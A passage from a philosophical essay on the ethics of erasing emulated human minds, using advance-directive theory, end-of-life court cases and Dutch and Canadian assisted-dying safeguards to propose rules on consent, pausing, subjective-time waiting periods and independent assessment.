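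The contract is defensible because the illness impairs her judgment for a few weeks, the treatment helps restore it, and she can then look back and decide whether she wants the same arrangement next time. She also benefits from the restraint she bears. Durham's copy isn't ill and has no release date. He bears the restraint, but the benefit goes to his original, who carries on living outside.

Dworkin compares the Jehovah's Witness to Ulysses, since the man wants to be tied "to the mast of his faith". But he thinks that a competent plea overrides the earlier wish. Dworkin, the main defender of earlier wishes, is therefore against Durham here. If the copy has capacity and wants to stop, his original's decision gives nobody a right to keep him running.

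A more sympathetic case is a woman who has had several depressions and knows that each lifted within six months. Before her scan, she asks the operator not to erase her in the first six months of any depression, whatever she says. Dworkin's example suggests that she too can cancel her earlier request, because he would give the Witness his transfusion even if the man were sure to regret it the next day. But the comparison isn't exact, because the Witness will be alive to regret his decision and live differently, which the woman could not do after being erased.

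That difference supports a delay, which the operator needs anyway to check her request. From her instruction, the operator knows how long she thought the checking should take and what pattern to look for. The operator should follow the instruction if this depression looks like the others, and offer to pause her in the meantime, since she might well prefer to skip the six months. If she has already been depressed for three years, the instruction no longer fits her situation. The operator should also measure any fixed delay in subjective time. A lock of 30 calendar days would last 300 subjective days for someone running at Ana's speed, and less than two for Durham's copy, whose computer runs him 17 times slower than the outside world.

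A person might also forbid erasure because she distrusts the operator. Suppose Ana had written "never erase me, even if I ask". She may have foreseen that the foundation could lower her mood until she asked. Her ban would then be a sensible restraint on the foundation more than on herself. An assessor should therefore demand unusually good evidence that nobody induced her request. Once the assessor has that evidence, the ban has served its purpose of protecting her, and enforcing it further would trap her.

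If she forbade erasure on religious grounds and has since lost her faith, the assessor should find out how she lost it. A competent person who has changed her mind over years of reading and argument may act on her new view. If she has lost capacity and begs to die, Dworkin's argument favours the ban, while Dresser would look at her suffering. Pausing her may again avoid choosing between these views, because she forbade the foundation to erase her but didn't oblige it to keep her awake.

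### Asking an earlier Ana

Nobody can ask the earlier Margo what she meant. The New Jersey Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1976 with Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman with severe brain damage whose family wanted her respirator removed. The President's Council on Bioethics quotes the judges, who imagined that she became "miraculously lucid for an interval", understood her condition, and decided. An operator with a backup might think it can actually do this, by running the backup and asking.

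Ana's backup would not quite be in the position of the lucid Quinlan in the thought experiment, who is the patient herself, judging her own condition. The backup would wake up as a third person who had never felt A's distress and would hear about it from the staff, much as a friend would. The foundation would be asking someone who remembers being well to guess.

An older state would represent the woman who signed the directive more accurately, but would have even less experience of life as an emulation. If the foundation still had the original scan and ran it, the person it consulted could explain what she had meant by "severe distress". But she would never have lived as an emulation, so she couldn't say whether doing so had changed her mind.

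She would also have interests of her own. If she says "erase A", she may be speaking for A's sake, or she may be horrified by what she could become and want it out of sight. If she says "keep A running", she may be afraid that the foundation will apply the same directive to her. Creating another person, with a life of her own to lose, is also a drastic way to interpret a document.

B is a better witness, because talking to her creates nobody and she has lived as an emulation for as long as A has. A's wish to have B erased may bias B, but probably not on a narrow matter, such as whether Ana would have counted loneliness as distress. The staff could reduce the need for witnesses by asking the emulated person to explain her directive when she confirms it, and keeping a recording of her explanation.

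Neither B nor a restored Ana could overrule A, because they can report only what Ana meant. If A has capacity, she is the best authority on whether she still means it.

### Ana's directive

A's request now matches the directive. Because Ana signed the directive before any operator had access to her mind, it is some evidence that neither the foundation nor a fault in the emulation caused A's wish. But if A withdrew her request, the directive would not keep it in force.

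The directive can't extend her request to B. Dworkin insists that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the circumstances that have arisen, and that others can't substitute their view of what would have suited the person's character. Ana wrote for one emulated person and made no decision about what should happen if one copy was in misery and another was content. In any case, B isn't in severe distress, so the terms don't apply to her, and she could revoke them if they did.

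Suppose that A has been in severe distress for 14 months, the repairs have failed, and she wants to live. Her situation meets the terms of her directive. If she has capacity, her wish to live cancels the directive, and the foundation would be killing her if it went ahead. Staff should not use the document to pressure her, for example by reminding her each week that she had wanted to be erased. They should ask her once whether she would like to withdraw or rewrite it. They should also check the log for anything that might have artificially produced her wish to live, and tell her if they find it.

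The case is harder if she has lost capacity because of a fault that can't be repaired. She forgets any explanation within a minute. She is distressed for most of the day, but every morning she asks someone to read her sister's letters aloud, and she worries whether her sister is eating properly. When the staff ask whether they should erase her, she says no.

On Dworkin's view, the staff should erase her anyway, because she can no longer run her life and left clear instructions while she could. On Jaworska's view, they shouldn't, because she still cares about her sister and can't hear the letters if she is dead. McMahan's answer depends on whether she is still a person, and someone who worries about her sister's meals surely is. Jaworska seems right about this case. The staff should treat her distress as best they can, and could perhaps run her in the mornings and pause her for the rest of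 the day.

The decision not to erase Ana also wrongs her earlier self, who may have signed the directive precisely because she dreaded becoming someone who forgot everything and said no. If a muddled objection is enough to stop the foundation, she could never have been sure that it would erase her as she asked. She might have added a clause like Mrs Cornel's, allowing the foundation to act even if she seemed to have changed her mind. That would prove she had foreseen the objection and strengthen Dworkin's case, but the foundation would still have to erase a frightened woman who was asking it not to.

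An emulated person could better protect herself by instructing the operator to test her regularly and tell her as soon as her capacity begins to fail, while she can still decide. She could then choose erasure, or a pause that ends only if someone finds a repair, and the operator would be acting on a decision she understood. This works only if the decline is gradual, and some people will put the decision off until it is too late, as people with dementia do. Still, it would have spared Ana from having to rely on a document that contradicted her later wishes.

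If A could express nothing and the staff could find no sign that she still valued anything, the directive would not override any present wish. Once the foundation had tried and failed to repair her, it would have good reason to do what Ana asked, but only to A.

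## Deciding when there is no wish to follow

Suppose Ana had never signed a directive, and A and B came from the foundation's second attempt to run her scan. In the first attempt, the tracing software missed a large share of the connections in her brain. The simulated body thrashed and cried out, and nobody could make sense of any sound it made. After two subjective days, the engineers paused the emulation. They still have its saved state and don't know whether to keep it.

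We have assumed that a faithful emulation is conscious, but this first run wasn't faithful, so it may have felt a great deal or nothing. It has never asked for anything and has left no instructions.

### What she would have chosen and what is good for her

Doctors and courts have two standards for when a patient can't decide for herself. Under *substituted judgment*, they try to make the choice she would have made. Under *best interests*, they ask what would be best for her, whether or not she would have chosen it.

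Substituted judgment would work quite well for A if a fault left her unable to communicate. She has lived for 65 subjective years, the staff have her letters, and B could tell them what she used to think about such things.

The substituted judgment standard works badly for someone who has never been well. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts used it in the *Saikewicz* case, which concerned a man who had been severely mentally disabled all his life. To imagine what he would have chosen if competent, the judges had to imagine a different man. The first run at least has a competent original, Ana. *Ending the Life of a Newborn* (Lindemann and Verkerk, 2008) defends the Dutch practice of ending the lives of some newborns and argues that parents provide a window, "smudged and dim", into the values their child might have had. Ana provides a clearer window, since whatever memories the first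 run has are hers. But her values are evidence of what a repaired emulation would want, and they reveal very little about how those two days felt.

The best-interests standard avoids this problem, because staff can compare a patient's possible futures without knowing her opinions. It fails if she has no experiences to compare, or if nobody can tell what her experiences are like. Staff can also apply it from the wrong point of view. Ana, who loved reading, might have thought life without it dreadful, but an emulation that has never read anything may not miss it. In *In re J*, an English case about a brain-damaged baby, one judge asked whether life would be intolerable "to that child", and the foundation should likewise ask whether life would be intolerable to the first run.

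### A patient who feels nothing

Anthony Bland was 17 when a crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989 cut off the oxygen to his brain. His brain stem survived, so he kept breathing, but his cortex had turned to fluid. He could feel nothing, and he had never said what he would want in such a state. His doctors and parents wanted to stop his tube feeding.

In *Airedale N.H.S. Trust -v- Bland* (1993), all five House of Lords judges agreed that it would be lawful to stop the treatment keeping Bland alive. Lord Goff held that substituted judgment was not part of English law. He thought the court should ask whether prolonging Bland's life by this treatment was in his interests, not whether dying was. Since the treatment could do nothing for Bland, Lord Goff saw nothing to weigh. Lord Keith doubted that even the best-interests test made sense in this case. He found it hard to compare existence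 with non-existence for someone who would never feel the slightest discomfort, and thought that living or dying must be a matter of complete indifference to such a patient.

An emulation would resemble Bland if its simulated brain stem kept a simulated heart beating while nothing above the brain stem worked. But the engineers would need to find out why. If the tissue had decayed before the scan, the information is gone, as Bland's cortex was. If somebody entered a wrong setting, the emulation is more like a patient under anaesthetic.

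The engineers would also be much less sure of their diagnosis than Bland's doctors, who could see fluid where his cortex should have been and had examined other patients in the same condition. The medical guidance cited in the case recommended waiting a year before confirming the diagnosis. Waiting makes sense for brains because they sometimes recover by themselves, but a broken emulation may be no better after a year of running. The engineers should pause it and spend the time looking for the fault.

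According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, the UK's highest court has since said that the fundamental question about such patients is whether it is lawful to give treatment, rather than whether it is lawful to withdraw it. By the same reasoning, an operator needs a reason to keep running an emulation that gains nothing from being run. This doesn't yet justify erasing the emulation, because its state survives when the operator stops running it, whereas Bland died after his doctors stopped feeding him.

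If nobody could ever recover a conscious person from that state, erasing the emulation wrongs no one and is permitted. But the operator doesn't owe it erasure, because something that feels nothing and never will is no better off erased. Relatives might want the file erased so that they can grieve, and the operator should listen to them, but for their sake rather than the emulation's.

The first run probably isn't like this, because it cried out and parts of its cortex were active. Lord Browne-Wilkinson stressed that his reasoning didn't cover a patient with even very slight awareness.

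### Suffering that nobody can relieve

*The Groningen Protocol* (Verhagen and Sauer, 2005) deals with patients who do feel something. Verhagen and Sauer, Dutch paediatricians who helped to write a protocol for ending the lives of certain newborns, describe three groups: babies who will die soon whatever anyone does, babies who depend on intensive care and have a very grim outlook, and babies who can live without intensive care but suffer in a way that no treatment relieves. The third group is the controversial one, because some of these babies could live for years.

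The protocol has five requirements. The diagnosis and prognosis must be certain, the suffering must be hopeless and unbearable, an independent doctor must confirm all this, both parents must consent, and the procedure must be carried out properly. Verhagen and Sauer think a long life expectancy increases the burden of suffering, and it was a consideration in 13 of the 22 cases they reviewed. This consideration applies most strongly to an emulation in constant pain, since its life has no natural end.

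People disagree about whether anyone can know that a baby's suffering is unbearable. Some critics of the protocol say that newborns feel pain but can't suffer, because suffering is distress at a threat to one's sense of self. Lindemann and Verkerk reply that babies can obviously suffer excruciating pain, and that doctors can assess it without a report from the baby. Even by the critics' definition, the first run might suffer more than any newborn, because it has fragments of 62 years of memories and may be aware that it is falling apart.

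An emulation's behaviour is less reliable evidence of pain than a baby's, however. Doctors can judge a newborn's pain from crying, movement, heart rate and blood pressure because the baby's nerves connect to its body in the normal way. If the brain was traced badly, an emulation might scream without feeling anything or lie still in agony. The staff should therefore also look at activity in the simulated pain pathways. If the two kinds of evidence conflict, they should assume there is pain, because a pause does the emulation very little harm.

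The Dutch practice also shows how easily outsiders can confuse disability with misery. All 22 babies had severe spina bifida. Lindemann and Verkerk cite critiques, including *Why the Groningen Protocol Should Be Rejected*, for the objection that many people with the condition could lead satisfactory lives. They agree about the condition in general, but say the protocol doesn't treat it, or disability as such, as a reason for ending a life. Yet the doctors' reasons included a predicted lack of self-sufficiency in all 22 cases and a predicted inability to communicate in 18, neither of which is suffering. An emulation that can't speak or look after itself may be content, and if so, neither Bland's case nor those of the Groningen babies are a precedent for ending its life.

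The first run resembles the third group in its apparent distress. But an operator can stop an emulation's suffering by pausing the machine it runs on, and the babies' doctors can't do the same because those babies don't depend on a machine. The foundation can therefore accept everything Verhagen and Sauer say about the cruelty of prolonging such a life and still only pause the first run. It also doesn't need to act on forecasts. Lindemann and Verkerk defend ending some babies' lives before the expected suffering begins, but an operator can wait and pause an emulation when the suffering starts.

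### Patients who accumulate

MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* quotes Sandberg's worry that his principle of analogy could leave operators with many incurable emulation "patients". This assumes that doctors may never unplug the human counterparts. But English doctors may stop treating a patient like the one in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland*, and Dutch doctors may go further with some newborns, so the same analogy allows operators to stop running the worst-off emulations. It doesn't cover those with some awareness and no great distress, such as an emulation that is permanently muddled but enjoys music. Those patients would accumulate. A doctor in the Bland case expected him to live for no more than another five years. An operator that produces ten damaged emulations a year will have about 50 patients at any time if each needs care for five years, but 1,000 after a century if none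 of them ever dies.

Pausing them all would solve the operator's problem, but it would not always be good for the patient. A pause is plainly better than continuing for an emulation in misery, but it takes away a life worth having from the one who enjoys music. An operator that pauses her to save electricity is treating her much as a hospital would if it sedated its cheerful patients to save on staff.

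Pausing can also postpone the decision indefinitely. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists have engineered with mental impairments, and points out that the machines would have no political lobby. A paused emulation has even less influence, because it cannot even cry. Each pause therefore needs a review date and a named person responsible for looking for a repair. Without them, the saved state will probably sit on a server until somebody deletes it to free up space or, worse, starts it out of curiosity.

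### Whether cost may count

Lord Browne-Wilkinson asked whether it was right to spend money on patients who would never be aware of anything while others went without dialysis. But he thought a judge deciding what would benefit one patient mustn't take this into account, and that Parliament should settle the question for everyone. Bland's hospital didn't rely on cost either, although two nurses spent four to five hours a day caring for him.

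This division makes sense for emulations too. Cost can help determine how much care all emulated patients get, but it can't show that a particular patient would be better off erased. An operator also has a weaker excuse than a hospital. Bland's hospital didn't injure him, but the foundation chose to start the first run knowing it might fail, and should have set money aside for that.

Running emulations slowly can also save money without ending anybody's life. Ten emulations at a tenth of human speed need roughly as much processing as one at full speed. They lose no experience, though visitors will seem to them to talk ten times too fast. Storing a paused state is cheaper still because it uses no processors, so the cost of storage is a poor reason to erase somebody who might recover.

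### Emulations that engineers discard

Failed first runs may not be rare. A scan doesn't contain most of the numbers a model needs, so engineers will probably try many combinations, compare each candidate with records of the original, and keep the closest match. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's key ethical issues.

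If the foundation had run 1,000 candidates for one subjective day each, and all of them were conscious, they would have had about 2.7 years of experience between them, much of it perhaps frightening. Bradley and Saad describe what the early stages might be like in their story of Emma. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. Later her mind resembles a dream or a psychosis, with sensations and emotions that don't fit together. Engineers adjusting a candidate might not notice when it passes from the first state to the second.

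They can avoid some of this by testing parts of the brain separately, checking that the neurons fire at plausible rates before running the whole brain, and having the software halt at signs of distress. As with copies, the loss from deleting a candidate is greater the longer it has run, and it also depends on how coherent the candidate has become.

Another problem is that the engineers are selecting for a match with Ana, which isn't the same as a good life. A candidate might remember nothing after the age of 40 and be quite happy. It is a failure as a copy of Ana, but it is also a woman with amnesia, and she can say whether she wants to live. Engineers should therefore ask any candidate that can answer before they discard it.

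Bradley and Saad deny that benefits to one life can offset harm to another, just as a thief doesn't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger. On that view, the existence of A and B doesn't justify the failures. The foundation might reply that the candidates aren't strangers, because every one of them began as Ana. If she agreed before the scan to risk a few short failures in order to survive, much as people accept the risk of a painful operation, her agreement provides some justification. But it wouldn't entitle the engineers to leave a distressed candidate running for another week because its data were interesting.

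### When erasure is the lesser misfortune

Bradley and Saad don't accept, as part of a general defence, the claim that destroying the Emmas was a lesser misfortune than keeping them in misery, because in making it OpenMind would admit to causing the misery. The claim also assumes that there were only two options, but OpenMind could have stopped hurting Emma or paused her. When an operator could promptly end a harm, erasure isn't the lesser misfortune, because ending the harm is better than either erasing the person or letting it continue.

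Admitting the harm is less damaging to an operator that acted carefully. In Bland's case, Lord Lowry saw no valid legal difference between withholding a treatment and abandoning one that a doctor had tried. If there were a difference, a doctor who never tried would be safer from the law than one who tried and failed. The foundation could similarly say that Ana was dying and wanted to be emulated, and that it did its best. If it tested its methods thoroughly and stopped at the first signs of distress, the failure may be a misfortune rather than a wrong. OpenMind can't make this defence, because Emma had no earlier life for it to save.

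Even if the foundation was careless, that is not a reason to refuse to erase the first run, just as a person's mistreatment is not a reason to ignore their request.

### When welfare alone is enough

Without a request, the operator owes an emulation erasure if three things are true:

1. It suffers severely whenever it runs.
2. Nothing the operator can change, including its surroundings, its speed and its sensitivity to pain, relieves the suffering enough to make its life bearable.
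3. There is no realistic prospect of a repair that would give *this* emulation a life worth living.

If all three conditions hold, storing the emulation can't benefit it and creates a risk that somebody will restart it. Even a small risk is then enough reason to erase it. If the third condition fails, the operator should keep the emulation paused and look for the repair.

There is a serious argument that the operator shouldn't set a higher threshold for erasing an emulation that can't ask for it than for erasing someone like A. Lord Goff quoted the Massachusetts judges in *Saikewicz*, who said that always making incompetent patients undergo what many rational people would decline would "downgrade the status of the incompetent person". An emulation that can't speak may suffer as badly as A does, and with a higher threshold, those least able to complain would suffer longest.

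But A's request is the best evidence that her life is bad for her, and nothing else lets her decide for herself that a possible cure isn't worth waiting for. When staff judge a silent emulation, they may mistake strangeness for misery, and their employer saves money if they erase it. The emulation also hasn't chosen to give up its chance of recovery.

So the staff should need stronger evidence on all three points before erasing the emulation, but they shouldn't require worse suffering. The threshold for stopping the run should be lower than the threshold for erasure on request, because a credible sign of severe distress is enough for a pause. That largely answers the Massachusetts judges, since a paused emulation isn't undergoing anything while the staff gather evidence. The stricter rule still has a real drawback, because it leaves the emulation exposed to a wrongful restart for longer than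 A would be.

Gathering the evidence could itself harm the first run, because the engineers have to run it to test a repair. They should keep each test to a few subjective seconds and have the software halt if the pain pathways become active. Suppose they try a dozen changes and the first run is in distress every time. They then rescan the preserved slices of Ana's brain and recover the missing connections. A and B came from that rescan, but it doesn't help the first run. To repair the first run's damaged network, the engineers would have to replace nearly all of it with the corrected one, which would produce another copy of Ana and leave nothing of the mind that cried out for two days. In that case the foundation owes the first run erasure. The foundation can keep the corrected scan, so the erasure doesn't take away any chance that Ana might live again.

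## Who should decide, and with what safeguards

The foundation's staff interviewed A, repaired her and brought in an outside assessor, and they would also give the command to erase her. They know her better than any outsider, but the foundation has a conflict of interest because it pays for her electricity and may have caused her distress. An operator in that position should supply evidence but have no vote on the erasure. The decision could then rest with an independent committee, a court, or A herself.

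### A committee, a court or the person alone

In IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposes a committee to oversee the start of a digital life, rather than its end. Nobody can consent to being created, so she would let a review board, a lawyer or a "certified cyberpsychiatrist" consent on the new mind's behalf, much as parents consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. Whoever consents must care more about the new mind's interests than about the experiment's success. The board would approve the work in stages, at first allowing only a small amount of consciousness for a short time. If instruments showed a serious problem, the engineers would promptly put the mind into a "sleep-mode".

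Such a board would suit the foundation's failed first run, which can't speak for itself. A can speak for herself, and a board that consented for her would take away her decision, so it should only check that her request is valid. Rothblatt also thinks that a digital copy and its biological original are the same person, and that the original's consent therefore covers the copy's creation. If a board applied that view to erasure, it could treat Ana's directive as the decision of both A and B, whatever they now want.

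Rothblatt expects the first digital minds to appear with little or no formal protection, because regulators will regard them as "just code". An early emulated person might therefore have no board to apply to, and a judge might not accept that she is a person. If a court does hear her, it can order the operator to hand her over, and she can appeal. But a six-month case would last five years for A at her usual speed.

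A built-in exit would let an emulated person erase herself without having to convince anyone, but nobody would check her request, and an operator could quietly disable the exit. Operators arguably owe her a more limited exit that lets her pause the emulation and contact an outsider privately, but the outsider would still have to decide whether she should be erased.

### The same imperfect people

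Chomanski doubts that regulators would protect emulations much better than operators do. We worry about operators because people with power over someone vulnerable may put their own interests first, or may not know enough to help. The regulators we appoint to license, monitor and punish operators are the same kind of people, and they have power too. If we could trust regulators to put emulations first, it is unclear why we couldn't trust operators to do the same.

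Chomanski supports this with the record of similar institutions. Some philosophers have proposed licensing parents, and critics reply that interest groups would capture the licensing body. Several studies of child protection found that mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Researchers also lack workable criteria for judging how well research review boards protect people. He makes the same objection to Sandberg's suggestion that emulated persons should own their hardware, because someone would have to enforce that ownership. Democratic control might help, but he doubts that voters would care enough to find out how officials treat emulations.

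The evidence about review boards is a weak argument against them, because it leaves open whether they work. The general argument also overlooks a difference in incentives. An assessor on a fixed salary may be just as selfish as the foundation's manager, but he saves no money if A is erased. The argument is therefore a good reason not to give anyone unchecked power, but a much weaker reason not to divide power among people with different interests.

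Chomanski proposes a market in which companies would compete to protect emulated persons, so that their protection wouldn't depend on anyone's kindness. He assumes that emulated persons can earn money and would spend some of it on protection. Each company would watch for neglected emulations because every one is a potential customer. Emulated persons might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes.

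Requests for erasure would distort the market, though. An agency that charges A by the month loses a customer if it helps her to be erased, while one that charges for each erasure has an incentive to encourage it. An agency's fee for assessing a request should therefore be the same whatever it concludes. An operator that wanted to get rid of someone might also steer her towards the most lenient agency.

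### Someone who can't pay or leave

A has been in severe distress for more than a year and may earn nothing, so no agency would profit from protecting her. She also couldn't switch to an agency unless the foundation handed over her state, and the foundation could secretly keep a copy. Somebody must be able to force the foundation to hand over her state and to inspect what it has kept. If the agencies do this, they become another set of powerful guardians, and if a court does it, the market depends on the kind of institution Chomanski distrusts.

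Chomanski suggests two measures that might help. If emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign a contract before their scan with an agency that would protect their emulation. Ana could have paid for A's protection in this way, although an agency paid in advance has less reason to work hard unless A can take the balance elsewhere. For emulations of animals, which can't sign contracts, he suggests letting third parties sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This could also protect something like the first run. He admits that such plaintiffs would profit from abuse, and hopes that operators' liability insurers would limit the problem. But damages for a wrongful erasure would not reach the person who was erased.

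A levy on operators would give emulated people more choice. Each operator would pay a fixed amount for every instance it runs, and each emulated person would choose which accredited agency received her share. A public body would have to collect the money and force operators to release people, but it wouldn't have to judge their requests.

### Safeguards in assisted-dying law

Laws on assisted dying already divide the work among several people. Dutch law has six requirements, which Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025* lists:

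1. The doctor is convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered.
2. The doctor is convinced that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement.
3. The doctor has told the patient about her situation and prospects.
4. Doctor and patient have concluded that there is no reasonable alternative.
5. At least one independent doctor has seen the patient and given a written opinion on the first four points.
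6. The doctor carries out the procedure with due medical care.

A committee made up of a lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist reviews each reported death.

The consultant must have no personal, organisational, hierarchical or financial tie to the doctor. In a 2025 case, a nursing-home doctor stayed in the room while the consultant questioned a woman with dementia. He said nothing, but she looked at him several times when asked a question, and the committee ruled that the consultation wasn't independent. The foundation would likewise be present at any interview held on its own servers.

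In another case, a doctor knew the psychiatrist who gave the second opinion both privately and professionally. The committee accepted that the psychiatrist could form his own opinion, but faulted the doctor for having no contact with him about the patient, because without discussing his findings she hadn't properly tested her own view. A's assessors should therefore reach their conclusions separately and then compare them.

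The Dutch committees received 10,341 reports in 2025, 3.8% more than in 2024. The reported deaths made up 5.97% of all deaths in the country. Reports based on psychiatric illness fell from 219 to 174. Legal staff initially judged that 95.29% of reports raised no questions, but a full committee still assessed these online. The committees found that doctors had failed to meet the requirements in seven cases. *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (Hermans, 2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, reports six such cases for 2024.

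Seven is a small number, but it could mean that doctors are careful or that the committees are lenient. The committees work mainly from what the doctor and the consultant submit. They judge the requirements about the request, the suffering and the alternatives only by whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced they were met. They also don't count refused requests, which the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie say may be more common than granted ones. An operator should have to report refusals too, because a person who was wrongly refused can still be helped.

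Other places also rely on review after the death. Belgium's Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia reviewed 4,486 registration documents in 2025. Practitioners in Ontario must notify the coroner of every assisted death, and the Office of the Chief Coroner's *MAiD Death Review Committee (MDRC) Report* (2025) examines how practitioners judge whether a condition is incurable. Such reviews may improve later decisions, but they cannot protect the patient who has died. Operators have more ways than doctors to produce a false request, so the main check on erasure should happen beforehand.

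Canada adds a waiting period. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2021) removed the requirement that a patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable, and the Government of Canada's *Medical assistance in dying* sets out separate safeguards for patients whose death is foreseeable and those whose death isn't. According to the CMPA, which represents Canadian doctors, the first group no longer has to wait ten days. For the second group, the assessment must last at least 90 days. An emulated person has no natural death to foresee, so she would belong in the second group. (A might not have qualified at all, because the Act as passed excluded people whose only medical condition was a mental illness.)

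### Ninety days on which clock

If A ran at ten times human speed, she would experience a waiting period of 90 calendar days as 900 days, or about two and a half years. At a tenth of human speed, she would experience it as nine days. The operator could therefore control how long she waits by changing her speed. It could even pause her for the whole period and then report that she hadn't changed her mind. The Carboncopies Foundation warns that money might determine how fast an emulation runs, in which case people on faster hardware would suffer longer before anyone decided whether to erase them.

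Counting only subjective days causes the opposite problem. At A's usual speed, 90 subjective days take nine calendar days, so the waiting period could end before an outside assessor finishes reading the file.

Whether a wait should be measured in subjective or calendar time depends on its purpose. A can reconsider, recover from a bad mood or respond to a repair only during time she lives through, so a period for reflection has to be measured in subjective time. The assessors need calendar time to find records and talk to witnesses. The law should therefore set a minimum for each, along with a maximum on the subjective time an operator may keep someone running in distress without a decision.

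If both minimums are 90 days, running A at human speed satisfies both. Suppose the assessors need 180 calendar days. The foundation could run her at human speed for half of that time and pause her for the rest, or run her at half human speed throughout. Either way she would live through 90 days instead of the 1,800 she would live through at her usual speed.

Slowing A isn't in itself an imposition, because the foundation has to run her at some speed and no speed is neutral. But it has drawbacks. If A ran at half human speed and B stayed at ten times human speed, B would live through 20 days for each of A's. A should be able to choose among the speeds that give the assessors enough time, and to return to her old speed if she withdraws her request.

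Pausing A takes away more, because she can't talk to anyone or change her mind while paused. The foundation should pause her only with her agreement, except for a few hours in an emergency, and the paused time shouldn't count towards her period of reflection. She has refused an open-ended pause, but she might accept a week.

In a Lethbridge News Now report, a campaigner called it cruel to make a woman endure "90 days of intolerable suffering" before an assisted death. Pausing A while assessors do their own work can spare her that part of the wait, but she has to be running to reflect. The foundation can at least count the time she has already spent towards the 90 days. If she asked for erasure before her interviews and repairs began, and they took 60 days at human speed, she should have only 30 days left.

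### How often assessors would be wrong

Suppose 1,000 emulated persons ask for erasure and 900 of the requests are valid. An assessor who misjudges 10% of the valid requests and 10% of the invalid ones would refuse 90 valid requests and grant 10 invalid ones. These numbers give a baseline for judging what a second assessor would change.

If two assessors must agree to approve a request, and their errors are independent, they will both wrongly approve an invalid request 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so only one invalid request gets through. But they will both approve a valid request only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so 171 people with valid requests are refused.

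A third assessor could decide the 180 cases in which the first two would disagree. The last two columns of the table show the results if half of each assessor's errors come from a misleading file that all the assessors read.

| Rule | Invalid granted, independent errors | Valid refused, independent errors | Invalid granted, shared file | Valid refused, shared file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
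| Two must agree | 1 | 171 | about 5 | about 133 |
| A third decides if two disagree | about 3 | about 25 | about 6 | about 52 |

Three assessors whose errors are independent make far fewer mistakes than one, both in granting invalid requests and in refusing valid ones. When they all work from the same file, the second assessor catches only about half of the invalid requests that the first would have granted, and the third catches no more. If all their errors came from the file, two assessors would do no better than one.

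Assessors of an emulated person get most of their evidence from the operator. If two assessors use the foundation's log and its readings of A's brain, they may agree because both relied on the same misleading data. One should start with the log, and the other with records from before the scan and an interview on separate hardware. The foundation shouldn't choose or pay either of them.

An emulated assessor could run at ten times human speed to keep up with A, but two copies of the same assessor would probably make the same mistakes. An emulated assessor would also have his own operator, who might pressure him.

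In the Netherlands, when two people close to each other ask to die together, a different consultant must see each of them. This happened 60 times in 2025. If A and B both asked for erasure, they should have separate assessors too, because a single assessor's mistaken view of Ana could end both their lives.

A wrongful erasure is worse than a wrongful refusal because nobody can reverse it, whereas a person who is wrongly refused can ask again, though she may suffer badly in the meantime. Under the rule that two assessors must agree, a second hearing with new assessors would cut wrongful refusals from 171 to about 32 and raise wrongful grants from one to about two. The third assessor achieves nearly the same result and makes fewer people wait for another hearing.

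Unlimited hearings would be dangerous. With two independent assessors each time, an invalid request heard 50 times would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and an operator might keep requesting hearings until it did. After one appeal, a further hearing should require new evidence or a real change in the person's situation.

### Carrying out an erasure

Five of the seven Dutch failures concerned how the doctor carried out the procedure. An operator could similarly make mistakes after a sound decision, such as deleting the wrong instance or missing a backup.

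If the assessors grant A's request, someone should tell B the date in advance. B has no veto, but she may know something the assessors don't, and she may want to say goodbye. The engineers should also check that B's new backup is on separate storage. A and B began as the same file, and some storage systems keep only one copy of data that two files share, so careless deletion of A could damage B.

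Then an assessor should ask A one last time, on hardware the foundation doesn't control. Canadian practitioners normally need a patient's express consent immediately before an assisted death. CAMAP's *Guidance on the Use of a Waiver of Final Consent* (2024) explains that a patient can waive this in writing, but practitioners may act on the waiver only if her natural death is reasonably foreseeable and she lost capacity after meeting all the other requirements. A still has capacity, so nobody should assume her consent. The assessor must ask the instance the engineers will erase, not a copy of her. If A says no or hesitates, the erasure doesn't go ahead, and she needn't explain why.

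If she confirms, the engineers pause her and keep her state for a short fixed period, perhaps a week, while somebody outside the foundation holds the key. This gives the assessor time to check that the engineers have stopped the right instance and found every copy, and gives anyone with late evidence of manipulation time to go to court. A should say beforehand whether she'd want to be woken to answer such evidence. If the yearly risk of a wrongful restart is 1%, as supposed earlier, a week's storage carries a risk of about 0.02%. If she finds even that risk unacceptable, the assessor should complete the checks before the engineers stop her.

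Nobody can prove that no copy of A exists, but the foundation can make a surviving copy unlikely and probably useless. Sandberg suggests encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware to protect emulated persons while they are running, and both would also help with erasure. If the foundation has always stored A under her own encryption key, and the key has never left a tamper-resistant chip, destroying the chip makes every stored copy unreadable, including any that the staff have forgotten. A copy that somebody made of her unencrypted state while she was running would still be readable.

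The assessor should trace everywhere A's state has been, including routine backups, crash reports and test machines. He must include his own hardware, because she moved there to talk to him and a copy may remain. After the engineers have overwritten whatever they find, a senior member of the foundation should sign a statement accepting personal liability if a copy turns up later.

Ana's old backup may survive A's erasure if B hasn't agreed to erase it too, and A needs to know that before she gives her final answer. Anyone with the backup and records full enough for an exact replay could recreate A, so the foundation should destroy those records when it erases her. For later review, it can keep a recording of her last confirmation, a list of the states it destroyed, and the assessors' reports, including their disagreements. Any check that needs the full records has to happen before they are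 destroyed, because nobody will be able to repeat it afterwards.
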